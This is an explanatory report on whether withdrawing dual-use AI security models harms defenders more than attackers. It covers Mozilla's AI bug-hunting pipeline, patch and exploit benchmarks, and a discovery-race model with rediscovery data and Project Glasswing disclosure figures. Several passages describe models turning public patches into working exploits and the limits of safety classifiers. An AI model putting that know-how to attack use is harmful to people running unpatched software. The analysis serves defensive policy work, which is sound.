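# When withdrawing a dual-use AI model hurts defenders more than attackers

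## How software flaws are found and fixed, and what a withdrawal interrupts

In computer security, a dual-use AI model is one that can help both defenders and attackers. It can find a flaw in a program for the people who will fix it, or for people who want to break in. Suppose a security team has used such a model to confirm forty flaws, and has fixed fifteen, when it loses access to the model overnight. Are the people who rely on that software now worse off, and have attackers lost as much as the team has?

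A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do what its owner does not want. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses a flaw to attack a system. Withdrawal means ending access that users already have, as Anthropic, a US developer, did in June 2026 when it cut off its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It differs from never granting access because users have already built work around the model, and some of that work is unfinished. For the team above, the unfinished work is its backlog of twenty-five known but unfixed flaws.

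### From discovery to an installed fix

Most flaws go through a standard process, which CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates flaw reports, describes in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the software's maker about a flaw privately and publishing it once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. When someone finds and reports a flaw, the maker checks the report, ranks it against the others, then writes, tests and publishes a fix. Everyone who runs the software still has to install it.

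Take one flaw in the Firefox browser. A web page can tell a table cell to stretch down over all the remaining rows, and Firefox stored the result in a field sixteen bits wide, which holds no number above 65,535. A page with more rows than that overflowed the field. Fuzzers, programs that feed software odd input until something breaks, missed this for years. It came to light in the AI-assisted bug hunt that Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes. (Mozilla makes Firefox; Mythos Preview is an earlier model in the Mythos line.)

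Mozilla ran many copies of the model in parallel. It gave each one a single source code file and told it, in effect, that the file contained a bug, which it should find and reproduce with a test case, an input that makes the program fail on demand. The model picks a possible flaw, writes an input to trigger it, runs the input, and drops the candidate if nothing breaks. Mozilla had earlier tried models that only read the code, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. If the model is withdrawn, discovery stops first, though Mozilla would still have its fuzzers, its own auditors and outside reports. But it shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, before this pipeline existed.

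Next, somebody has to check that the flaw is real, new and serious. Anthropic scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and passes findings to six outside security firms, whose staff reproduce each failure and write the report. As of 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws; the firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic says human review limits the pace, so the reviewers would still have a long backlog to work through if the models were withdrawn. Other firms told the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, that AI increasingly helps them confirm and rank flaws. Without the models, those firms would have to go back to sorting flaws by hand.

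The next step is to write a patch. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents (models that can run commands and edit files) on 920 old flaws from 139 open-source projects. The newer models wrote a working patch 83 to 87% of the time when they were given a flaw and the input that triggers it, and 38 to 66% of the time when they had only the code and had to find a flaw themselves.

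The change between model generations is more relevant to a withdrawal. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the patch-only score rose from 82 to 84%, while the score for the whole route doubled from 19 to 38%. The comparison is rough because the older model faced a smaller set of tasks. Google's models show much the same pattern, but OpenAI's improved a lot on both scores. Still, a team that has to fall back on an older model would probably lose more in discovery than in patch writing.

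Those patch scores overstate the models' ability, though. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 213 tasks in which the mistake lies somewhere other than where the program crashes. Patches from the three best agents stopped the original crash over 97% of the time. The pass rate fell to 75–82% when the researchers tried further crashing inputs, and to about half when they also checked that the program still behaved properly.

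One of their examples comes from mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler should bundle a call's arguments into an array when there are enough of them, but a wrong constant made it skip a case. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an unbundled value as an array and read memory it should not have. The project's developers fixed the compiler. The agent instead added a check where the crash appeared, which stopped that crash but left the compiler producing bad code.

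An AI-written patch is a draft, and Shi and colleagues advise treating it as a candidate for review. If the model is withdrawn, defenders lose that drafting, and how much this hurts depends on who was writing the patches before. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme of early access for selected defenders, reports that companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in code they owned. A withdrawal would disrupt repairs at firms working that way within days, but it would not disrupt the repairs of a volunteer who writes every fix by hand.

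Testing and release depend much less on the model. An agent can write and run tests, but somebody has to decide that a fix is safe to ship, and the FCA asks firms to look for bottlenecks in patch testing and change control. At Mozilla, over 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others tested fixes and managed releases. A fix takes longer to reach users when it has to pass through several versions of the software. A fix for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, goes into the main version, then the stable branches, then the versions that Ubuntu or Android ship. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports that this often takes dozens of days, and that some fixes have gone missing along the way for more than half a year.

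Installing fixes is slower still. AI models were not speeding up this step much for defenders, so withdrawing one does not interrupt it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations in Verizon's annual breach study had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year before. Information Security Buzz reports from the same study that the median time to fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

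### What happens to the backlog

When the team with twenty-five unfixed flaws loses its model, attackers learn nothing about those flaws. The team keeps its list, test cases and any finished patches, and its users are at first in the same danger as before. Any harm comes from delay. The team finds new flaws more slowly, but repair of the known ones slows only where the model was confirming flaws or writing patches.

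Delay matters because someone else may find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery. CERT/CC's rule of thumb is that if one person can find a flaw, somebody else can too, and Anthropic later learned that others had already reported some of the flaws in its confirmed count. But attackers never use most flaws. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, on guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), puts the number of flaws catalogued in 2025 at more than 40,000 and the number newly exploited at about 400. About 40 of those were zero-days, flaws that attackers exploited before they were public or had a fix. At that overall rate of one exploited flaw in a hundred, a backlog of twenty-five might well contain nothing that anyone will ever attack. But the rate dates from a time when few people had the skill to write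 exploits, and it will be too low if AI makes them easy to write.

Some defenders may welcome a pause in discovery in the short run. By November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Several maintainers had told the company months earlier that they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down. These maintainers need help with patches right now, not more findings, and a withdrawal takes that help away too if it came from the same model.

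A team that loses a model can also switch to another. Mozilla calls it "trivial" to swap in a different model once the surrounding pipeline exists, and the firms that spoke to the FCA said their results depend more on tools, controls and people than on which model they use. This limits the damage from a withdrawal, though Mozilla was talking about upgrades. It found that a better model improves the whole pipeline, from finding a flaw to explaining it, so a weaker one presumably makes each step worse. A team that pasted code into the withdrawn model and had no pipeline of its own has more to replace.

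### Why the same finding serves both sides

Mozilla's engineers want bug reports to include a test case that crashes Firefox, because it shows where the mistake is and lets them check the repair. An attacker wants the same file because it shows where the mistake is, so the finding can be used for attack as well as defense.

Bruce Schneier argues in Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that a defender who patches a flaw denies it to attackers for good. A defender can also fix a flaw without first building an exploit to see whether it is dangerous. Mozilla generally looks at the kind of crash and assumes the worst. An attacker has to turn the crash into control of the machine, which is harder and, against a browser, usually requires chaining several exploits together.

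Defenders lose some of their advantage between publishing a patch and installing it, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and work back to the mistake. This is called patch diffing, and it used to take experts days or weeks. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how fast Anthropic's models could do it, using 18 past security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. (An N-day is a flaw that is already public but that some users have yet to patch.) Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla had put the fix for that first flaw in its public code 18 days before it released the corrected browser. The test targeted only the engine, so a real attacker would still have had to get past Firefox's other defences.

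Hiding the source code offers limited protection. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents only the compiled programs from before and after a fix, with safeguards switched off. The best agent triggered the flaw in 88 of 100 tasks and fully exploited it in 20. On a subset of 20 tasks, having the patched copy raised its exploit rate from 10% to 25%. With standard protections compiled in, it could repeat only two of its 20 full exploits, so the danger depends partly on how the program was compiled.

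Users often get no warning after a flaw is patched but before it is publicly announced. In the dataset behind *PoCEvolve* (2026), software makers had patched 97.1% of the flaws before they were announced, with a median gap of 18 days.

A withdrawal could also protect people at this stage. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 managed two exploits, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each, and the other models none. If attackers had been using the strongest model and had nothing close to it, withdrawing it would give everyone more time to install updates. It would also slow the teams still writing patches, so the net effect depends largely on what tools attackers still have.

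### Ways to restrict a model

"Cutting off a model" covers several quite different measures:

- Total recall ends access for everyone. Work that depends on the model stops on the same day for defenders and attackers.
- A ban on some users is narrower on paper. In practice it can spread: the US decision of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes such limits, points out that all users ended up shut out, American defenders included.
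- A stricter safety classifier leaves the model running. The classifier is a separate AI system that blocks requests or answers it judges dangerous. A team might keep patch writing and lose discovery, depending on where the developer draws the line.
- Vetted access gives a less restricted version to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does this for security professionals.
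- Never releasing a model interrupts nobody's work, because nobody has built any on it. The flaws it would have found stay in the software.

Developers combine these measures. In May 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the public while about 50 partner organisations used it. It is hard to decide what a classifier should block because, as noted above, a request for a test case reads the same whoever sends it. Blocking only exploits would spare much defensive work, since defenders can often stop at the crash, but it could still block some. For example, Mozilla looks for ways out of Firefox's sandbox, the walled-off process that handles web pages. It has the model assume that an attacker already controls that process and try to break out, which would be hard for a classifier to distinguish from an attack.

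Every form of withdrawal assumes that the developer still controls the model. A hosted model stays under that control because its parameters, the numbers learned in training that make it work, sit on servers run by the developer or its partners. Users send requests over the internet, and the operator can refuse them at any time. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. The developer can take down the download page, but it cannot reach the copies already on other people's machines or see what those people do with them. Schneier expects company monitoring to matter less as more people run powerful models locally.

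An attacker who has an open-weight model keeps it through any recall, and so does a team with a backlog of repairs if it has installed one as a fallback. The NCSC advises organisations that use hosted models to consider where the model physically runs and which country's law applies to it. This is especially relevant to a team that depends on a hosted model for repairs, because a withdrawal could interrupt them.

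## A simple model of who loses more

Withdrawing a model slows both sides' search for flaws, so its effect depends on which side it slows more. Suppose attackers find a given undiscovered flaw at a monthly rate *a* and defenders find it at a monthly rate *d*. A rate of 0.02 means roughly a 2% chance each month, or an average wait of 50 months for a group searching alone. The rates below are illustrative round numbers, not estimates for any real AI model.

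### The race to find a flaw

Suppose the two sides search independently and at steady rates. In any given hour, the chance that attackers find the flaw is proportional to *a*, and the chance that defenders find it is proportional to *d*. If somebody does find it in that hour, the chance that it was the attackers is

*a* / (*a* + *d*)

The same holds for every other hour, so this is also the attackers' overall chance of getting there first.

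Now suppose a lasting withdrawal changes the rates to *a′* and *d′*. The attackers' chance depends only on the ratio between the two rates, so it goes up exactly when

*a′*/*a* > *d′*/*d*

In words, the withdrawal harms defenders when attackers keep a larger share of their old speed than defenders do.

Suppose defenders work at a rate of 0.10 and attackers at 0.02. Attackers then finish first with probability 0.02/0.12, or 16.7%. Withdrawing the AI model cuts the defenders' rate to 0.04, which is 40% of their original speed. If attackers have decent substitutes and keep 75% of their speed (0.015), their chance of finishing first rises to 27.3%. If they depended on the withdrawn model and keep only 25% (0.005), it falls to 11.1%. So defenders can lose more than half their speed and still be more likely to finish first than before, as long as attackers lose a larger share of theirs.

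These figures assume that the withdrawal is permanent. Suppose instead that it lasts 18 days, attackers have substitutes, and both sides then immediately return to their old rates. The chance that anyone finds a given flaw in those 18 days is only about 3%, so the attackers' overall chance rises only from 16.7% to about 17.0%, or three or four extra flaws in every thousand. A six-month interruption would raise it to 19.6%, and a year-long one to 21.8%. A short interruption could still do lasting damage if defenders don't return to their old speed afterwards, for example because a team has moved its engineers to other work.

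### Adding the time it takes to fix

Finding a flaw first doesn't protect anyone until the fix is in place. Let *f* be the monthly rate at which defenders finish repairing a flaw they know about. To stay safe, they have to find the flaw before attackers do and then finish the repair before attackers find it too. The chance that attackers get hold of a working flaw becomes

1 − [*d* / (*a* + *d*)] × [*f* / (*a* + *f*)]

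With *f* at 0.5, a repair takes two months on average. The attackers' chance is then 19.9% before the withdrawal and, if they have substitutes, 29.4% after it. The chance rises to 31.4% if the withdrawal also halves the speed of repair, so most of the increase in this example comes from the slower search.

The backlog is different because defenders have already found these flaws. Only the second bracket applies, so the attackers' chance is *a* / (*a* + *f*), which depends on how fast they work relative to the speed of repair. For the team with twenty-five known but unfixed flaws, attackers would find each one in time with probability 3.8% before the withdrawal, or about one flaw in the whole backlog. If attackers slow to 0.015 and repairs don't slow, the expected number drops to 0.7. If repairs also slow by half, it rises to 1.4. A withdrawal that doesn't slow repairs can therefore make a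 backlog safer while making undiscovered flaws more dangerous.

The chance of losing the race also leaves out how long attackers can use a flaw. If they find it first, they can use it until defenders find and fix it. At the original rates, that takes 12 months on average. After the withdrawal it takes 27, because defenders now need 25 months just to find the flaw. The last column of the table averages this time over all flaws, including those attackers never get to use.

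| Situation | Attackers find it first | Attackers find it before the fix | Average months of exposure per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 16.7% | 19.9% | 2.1 |
| Attackers have substitutes | 27.3% | 29.4% | 7.4 |
| Attackers have substitutes, and repair slows by half | 27.3% | 31.4% | 8.1 |
| Attackers depended on the withdrawn AI model | 11.1% | 12.0% | 3.0 |

In the bottom row, attackers win fewer races, but the flaws they do win stay open for so long that total exposure rises by nearly half. This makes the simple test hard to rely on alone. Whether races won or total exposure matters more depends on the attack. A criminal group that hits everyone in the first week gains little from the extra months, but a spy agency that wants to stay hidden in a network gains a lot. The exposure figures are probably too high, because attackers often reveal a flaw by using it.

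### What the rediscovery studies measured

Studies of rediscovery come closest to measuring such rates. There are two main ones, both from 2017, and they reached quite different answers.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws from the bug records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Nearly all were rated high or critical. At least two separate parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL figure is based on only two flaws out of 57. An earlier version of the study put the browser rates about three points higher, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's automatic testing had generated.

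This method misses many rediscoveries. Hardly anyone has a reason to report a flaw again once its patch is public, so the method can count only second reports that came in before then. The records were also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a severe OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. The method may also count some finds as independent when they weren't, since researchers watch where their colleagues are finding bugs and look in the same place.

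In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits from between 2002 and 2016, using data available to their employer, the research institute RAND. All the exploits were for flaws that had no public fix when a private group found them. After a year, outsiders had found and made public about 5.7% of the flaws. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Herr and colleagues looked at whether two parties had reported the same flaw to the software's maker, whereas Ablon and Bogart looked at whether flaws in one secret collection had become publicly known. The flaws also differed, because exploit developers keep those that suit their purpose, while a browser's bug tracker records all kinds. About 60% of the RAND flaws were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's, and only 127 had reliable dates. Herr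 and colleagues accept that the questions differ but still think the RAND rate is too low, especially its figure of under 1% in the first 90 days. Their own three-month figures were 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

Neither study gives a value for *a*. Neither dataset includes attackers who find a flaw and keep quiet about it, so both probably understate how often somebody else already knows. The RAND figure measures how fast the public discovers flaws that exploit holders already know about, so it is closer to *d*. It is about 0.005 a month, far below the 0.10 in the example. Both studies also predate AI tools that can search a whole code base. The rates in the example are therefore guesses, but the test depends only on the share of its speed that each side keeps.

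The studies are more useful for checking the assumption of steady rates. The RAND data fit it fairly well. At a steady rate with an average life of 6.9 years, a quarter of the exploits would be dead after 2.0 years and a quarter would survive past 9.6. The real figures were about 1.5 and 9.5. The browser data don't fit the assumption. Other people had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws again within a month. At a steady rate, more than half would be reported again within a year, but the actual figure was about 10%. Patching a flaw ends the count of repeat reports, and some flaws are much easier to find than others.

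If a flaw is ten times easier for both sides to find, *a* and *d* both rise tenfold and the attackers' chance of finding it first stays at 16.7%. But repair is no faster, so attackers are more likely to find the flaw before it is fixed. Before the withdrawal, that chance is 40.5%, compared with 19.9% for an ordinary flaw. A withdrawal that leaves attackers with substitutes raises it to 44.1%, or to 54.5% if it also halves the speed of repair. When a flaw is easy to find, losing help with repairs can therefore hurt defenders more than losing help with the search.

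### Theories of attack and defence

The phrase "offence-defence balance" comes from the study of war, where it means roughly how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that people also use it for the temptation to attack, the amount of damage, or the cost and inconvenience to each side. He thinks deciding which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. Similarly, the test above checks whether the withdrawal raises the share of races that attackers win, regardless of whether that share starts at one in six or five in six.

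But the starting point does determine how much is at stake. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla (2005) doubted that hunting for flaws was worth the effort, arguing that attackers were unlikely to find the same ones. If *a* is 0.002, attackers win only 2.0% of races, and a withdrawal that leaves them with substitutes raises this to 3.6%. The direction is the same as before, but few people would notice the change. The higher rediscovery rates in Herr and colleagues count against Rescorla's premise, and cheap AI search probably weakens it further.

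A more serious challenge comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. They asked what happens when both sides put more effort into finding flaws. In their model a system has *N* flaws, attackers find *A* of them at random, and defenders find *D* of them at random. Attackers can use whatever they found and the defenders missed, which on average is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

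If there are ten flaws and both sides search equally hard, attackers end up with 1.6 usable flaws when each side finds two, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 when each finds eight, and none when each finds all ten. More searching by both sides helps attackers at first because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but it later helps defenders because they miss so few.

A withdrawal moves both sides back along that curve. If each side drops from eight flaws to five, both have lost the same share of their speed, yet attackers go from 1.6 usable flaws to 2.5. By the race test, nothing should have changed. The two calculations disagree because the race runs until somebody finds the flaw, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe count the usable flaws attackers have after a fixed period. Over a fixed period, a withdrawal that slows both sides equally hurts defenders if they were close to finding every flaw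 and helps them if they were far from it, as when each side falls from five flaws to two.

Most software is probably far from that point. AI tools were still finding many flaws in late 2026, and programs keep changing, with new features and some repairs adding new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves this out by assuming that no flaws appear during the period. They think automated search would clearly favour defenders in the long run if it let them find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. A small, stable, heavily tested program might get there. For other software, slowing both sides equally would mean that attackers find fewer flaws in the next few months. That favours withdrawal, but it delays attackers without changing which side has the advantage in the long run.

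Assuming that all attackers have the same rate is also a weakness of the model. Attackers range from intelligence agencies to teenagers, and a withdrawal affects them very differently. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask a related question, whether publishing research that people could misuse helps attackers or defenders more. They argue that publication makes the biggest difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

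The same reasoning applies when access ends. Suppose state-backed groups with their own tools account for 0.012 of the attackers' 0.02, and middling criminals who rely on the AI model account for the other 0.008. If the withdrawal doesn't affect the state groups but cuts the criminals to 0.003, the total is 0.015, the same as in the case where attackers have substitutes. This total doesn't show that the criminals have lost more than half their speed. A hospital that worries mainly about criminals could be safer after this withdrawal, even though a defence contractor that worries about foreign spies would not be.

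Shevlane and Dafoe use this point against a common excuse for publishing, that capable attackers will get the knowledge regardless. When OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students built and released their own version to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable. They would also set aside the argument that another group will soon publish the same thing, and ask what rule the whole field should follow. For withdrawals, the question is what would happen if every developer cut off comparable models at the same time. Attackers would lose their hosted substitutes, but so would the defenders who had planned to switch to them.

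They also explain why knowledge of software flaws tends to favour defence. A patch is usually quick to write, removes the flaw completely, and spreads easily through automatic updates. Each of these makes *f* large. Under these conditions, defenders gain a lot from an AI model that finds flaws and lose a lot when it is withdrawn. If patches are slow, incomplete or hard to distribute, finding flaws faster does little good, so defenders lose little without the model.

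### Organisations that install fixes late

Many organisations are in that position. Murphy and Stone (2025) call them "trailing-edge organizations" in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, meaning firms with old software, few security staff and slow updates. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Murphy and Stone argue that offence-defence theory fits such firms badly because it assumes that defenders notice a growing threat and spend more to meet it.

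Their main example is Equifax, the US credit bureau. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw and a fix. Defenders had found the flaw first, but that did not protect Equifax. The company patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans. An earlier audit had told Equifax to automate its patching and keep a proper inventory of its systems, but it had done neither in time.

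For a firm like this, the race that matters starts when the patch is released. Suppose attackers turn patches into attacks on the firm at a rate of 0.10 a month, and the firm installs them at a rate of 0.20, or after five months on average. Attackers then strike before the patch is installed a third of the time. The firm wasn't using AI to install patches, so withdrawing the model doesn't slow it down. If attackers keep 75% of their speed after the withdrawal, they strike first only 27% of the time. The withdrawal therefore lowers the firm's risk from published flaws, which are a large part of the risk trailing-edge firms face, even though it raises the risk from undiscovered ones.

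This benefit may be small in practice, since turning a published flaw into an attack often takes less skill than finding a new one. One of the two authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5, now a very old model, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from their public descriptions and the projects' code history. Attackers who lose the best AI model can use a similar older model against a neglected server. The Firefox exploit tests showed a wider gap between models against a well-defended target, but trailing-edge firms are not well defended. They also depend on other companies to find the flaws in the software they buy, so they are eventually affected if those companies find flaws more slowly.

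These firms used to be protected because skilled attackers were scarce and had more worthwhile targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end that by making each extra attack cheap. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect the same in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, and add that restricting any single deployment does little once capable models have spread. If so, attackers keep nearly all their speed after a withdrawal, and almost any loss to defenders makes the withdrawal harmful. That conclusion seems too sweeping when the strongest AI model is withdrawn, at least in the months before others catch up. But those months help a trailing-edge firm only if it uses them to improve its security, and Equifax had spent two years on a security plan without meeting several of the plan's main goals.

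### When both sides use similar models

So far the two sides in the model have searched independently. If they use the same AI model, or similar ones, they will tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe anticipated this and worked out that it favours defenders, because attackers find fewer flaws that the defenders have missed. They suggested collecting data on how much the flaws found by different automated tools overlap.

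Their result assumes that a flaw is harmless once both sides have found it, which is true only if the fix is already in place. Overlap also makes a backlog of unfixed flaws more dangerous, because an attacker's AI model is likely to soon find the kind of flaw that a defender's model has just found. Herr and colleagues counted finds made with shared tools as rediscovery, since attackers can run publicly available tools too.

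A withdrawal can also change how much overlap there is between the flaws that defenders and attackers find. If both move to the same second-best AI model, they will still find much the same flaws as each other, but fewer. If attackers move to another AI model while defenders go back to reading code by hand, attackers will find kinds of flaws that human reviewers tend to miss. That could hurt defenders even if both sides kept the same share of their original speed.

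In the extreme case, where anyone who runs the AI model finds the same flaws almost at once, *a* and *d* hardly matter. The outcome then depends on how long defenders have the model to themselves and how fast they can fix what it finds. Suppose they get it three months before attackers have anything as good, and finish repairs at the same rate of 0.5 a month. When attackers arrive, 22% of the flaws are still open. Now suppose the model is withdrawn after two months, which halves the speed of repair. If attackers were waiting for a different AI model, they still arrive at three months and find 29% of the flaws open. The withdrawal would have to delay them by another month to bring that figure back down to 22%.

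## What access gave defenders: Project Glasswing

In spring 2026, Project Glasswing gave some defenders this kind of head start. Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview on their own code and on open-source software, while everyone else had to use weaker models. The selected organisations' results are the best measure so far of what defenders lose when a model is withdrawn. The measure is indirect because the results show what happened when access began, and a team that later loses a model keeps its pipeline and whatever it has learned.

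Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April with twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, got access at the same time, and IBM joined in May. On 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. The US order later that month named two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

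### How many more flaws the partners published

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the partners with firms that had no way to join, because flaw counts change for many reasons and a before-and-after comparison of the partners alone would prove little. The data cover 177,104 flaws that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. All but 720 have a CVE identifier, a number in the industry's common catalogue of published flaws. The rest appear only in China's national database.

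Mosk's treated group is the twelve launch partners and IBM, and the main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models in September 2025, so none of them could get Mythos Preview in April or June, whereas large firms elsewhere might have been among the 150 newcomers. The Chinese firms also make similar products, such as phones, cameras and network equipment, with software often written in programming languages that allow memory errors. They did have Chinese AI models, so the comparison measures how much Mythos Preview added over weaker AI tools, not how much it added over having no AI.

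Chinese disclosure law could have skewed the comparison. Firms must report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April, Chinese counts would have dropped and the partners would have looked better than they were. Mosk looked for signs of this and found none. After the launch, the number of flaws that Chinese firms published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month, and the number published through independent bodies rose from 99 to 123.

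The method is called difference-in-differences. For each firm and month between October 2025 and September 2026, Mosk takes the number of flaws published, *N*, and fits

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

The firm effect accounts for some firms always publishing more than others, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected all firms at once. Access is 1 for a partner that has the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much faster the partners' counts grew than the Chinese firms'. The estimate of β is 0.784. Since *e*^0.784 is about 2.2, the partners' disclosures rose by about 120%, or roughly 36 extra flaws a month for a firm that used to publish 29.

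The result doesn't depend on any one company, since leaving out each partner in turn gives values of β from 0.69 to 0.87. When Mosk reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect vanished. The increase included serious flaws. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet without a password roughly doubled. Flaws that no crash can confirm, such as a missing permission check, also roughly doubled, which suggests that the model was useful for finding more than memory errors.

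The firms probably weren't just publishing a backlog of old reports, since the median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited over 90 days did not change. The short gap doesn't prove that the flaws were fixed quickly, because, as Mosk points out, a vendor that finds its own flaw may reserve the identifier only when the fix is ready.

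The 120% rise may overstate what defenders would lose without Mythos Preview. When Mosk compared the partners with 26 large non-Chinese firms instead, the rise was only about 40% and barely distinguishable from chance. But 40% may well be too low, because that comparison stops in May, before most of the growth, and some of the 26 firms may have been among the organisations with access that Anthropic didn't name. Oracle is one of the 26, for example, and Anthropic wrote in May that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

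The other reason is that Chinese firms also lacked Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Anthropic released in February. When Mosk estimated a separate jump from February onwards, it accounted for a rise of about 57%, and access to Mythos Preview accounted for a further 63%. This split probably overstates the effect of Opus 4.6, because the partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. Still, a defender who loses the best model but keeps the next best would probably lose only part of the gain.

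Most of the growth came some time after the partners got access, as Mosk's monthly averages for individual firms show:

| Firm | Before April 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| IBM | 48 | 49 | 244 |
| Apple | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Cisco | 28 | 30 | 75 |
| Palo Alto Networks | 5 | 15 | 14 |
| Linux Foundation | 9 | 13 | 10 |
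| Oracle (not a launch partner) | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Huawei (no access) | 19 | 16 | 12 |

This delay is to be expected because firms usually fix a flaw before they publish it. Better public models may also have added to the counts by the summer. Because of the delay, public counts are a poor early warning of the damage from a withdrawal. If Anthropic had cut the partners off at the end of May, they would still have had months of findings to publish, and the counts would probably have kept rising for a while.

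### Whether repairs kept up

Mosk found no sign that the large number of new flaws slowed repairs. One test uses records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and records when it reported each flaw and when a fix came out. The partners fixed these flaws about as fast as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package fixes from many projects for their users, still took a median of one day to ship a fix for a partner's flaw.

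But these tests include only flaws that had already become public, nearly all with a fix. A flaw still in a queue at Microsoft doesn't appear in the data, and the queues seem to have been long. After a month, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, most of them still secret. Mosk's estimate is only about 470 extra disclosures a month, of all severities, across thirteen firms. The two figures cover different groups, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain much of it.

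According to Anthropic, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in that first month. Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure that handles internet traffic, had found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. A firm with that many known bugs would still have plenty to fix if it lost Mythos Preview, but it might fix them more slowly, since many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches, as Anthropic said in June. This is the case in the model above where a withdrawal lowers the rate of repair, *f*, while the backlog is large.

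No comparable figures are public for the partners' own backlogs, but Anthropic publishes them for its separate scan of open-source projects. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Over those five months, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that pace, they would need almost four years to patch the flaws already reported.

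That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some of them are false alarms. Some maintainers also fix flaws without telling anyone, and many of the reports were recent. But these numbers leave out the findings still waiting to be reported. Of the 6,009 findings that the outside security firms had confirmed, only 1,862 had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that nobody planned to fix, but others were real bugs that Anthropic and the firms had lacked the capacity to report.

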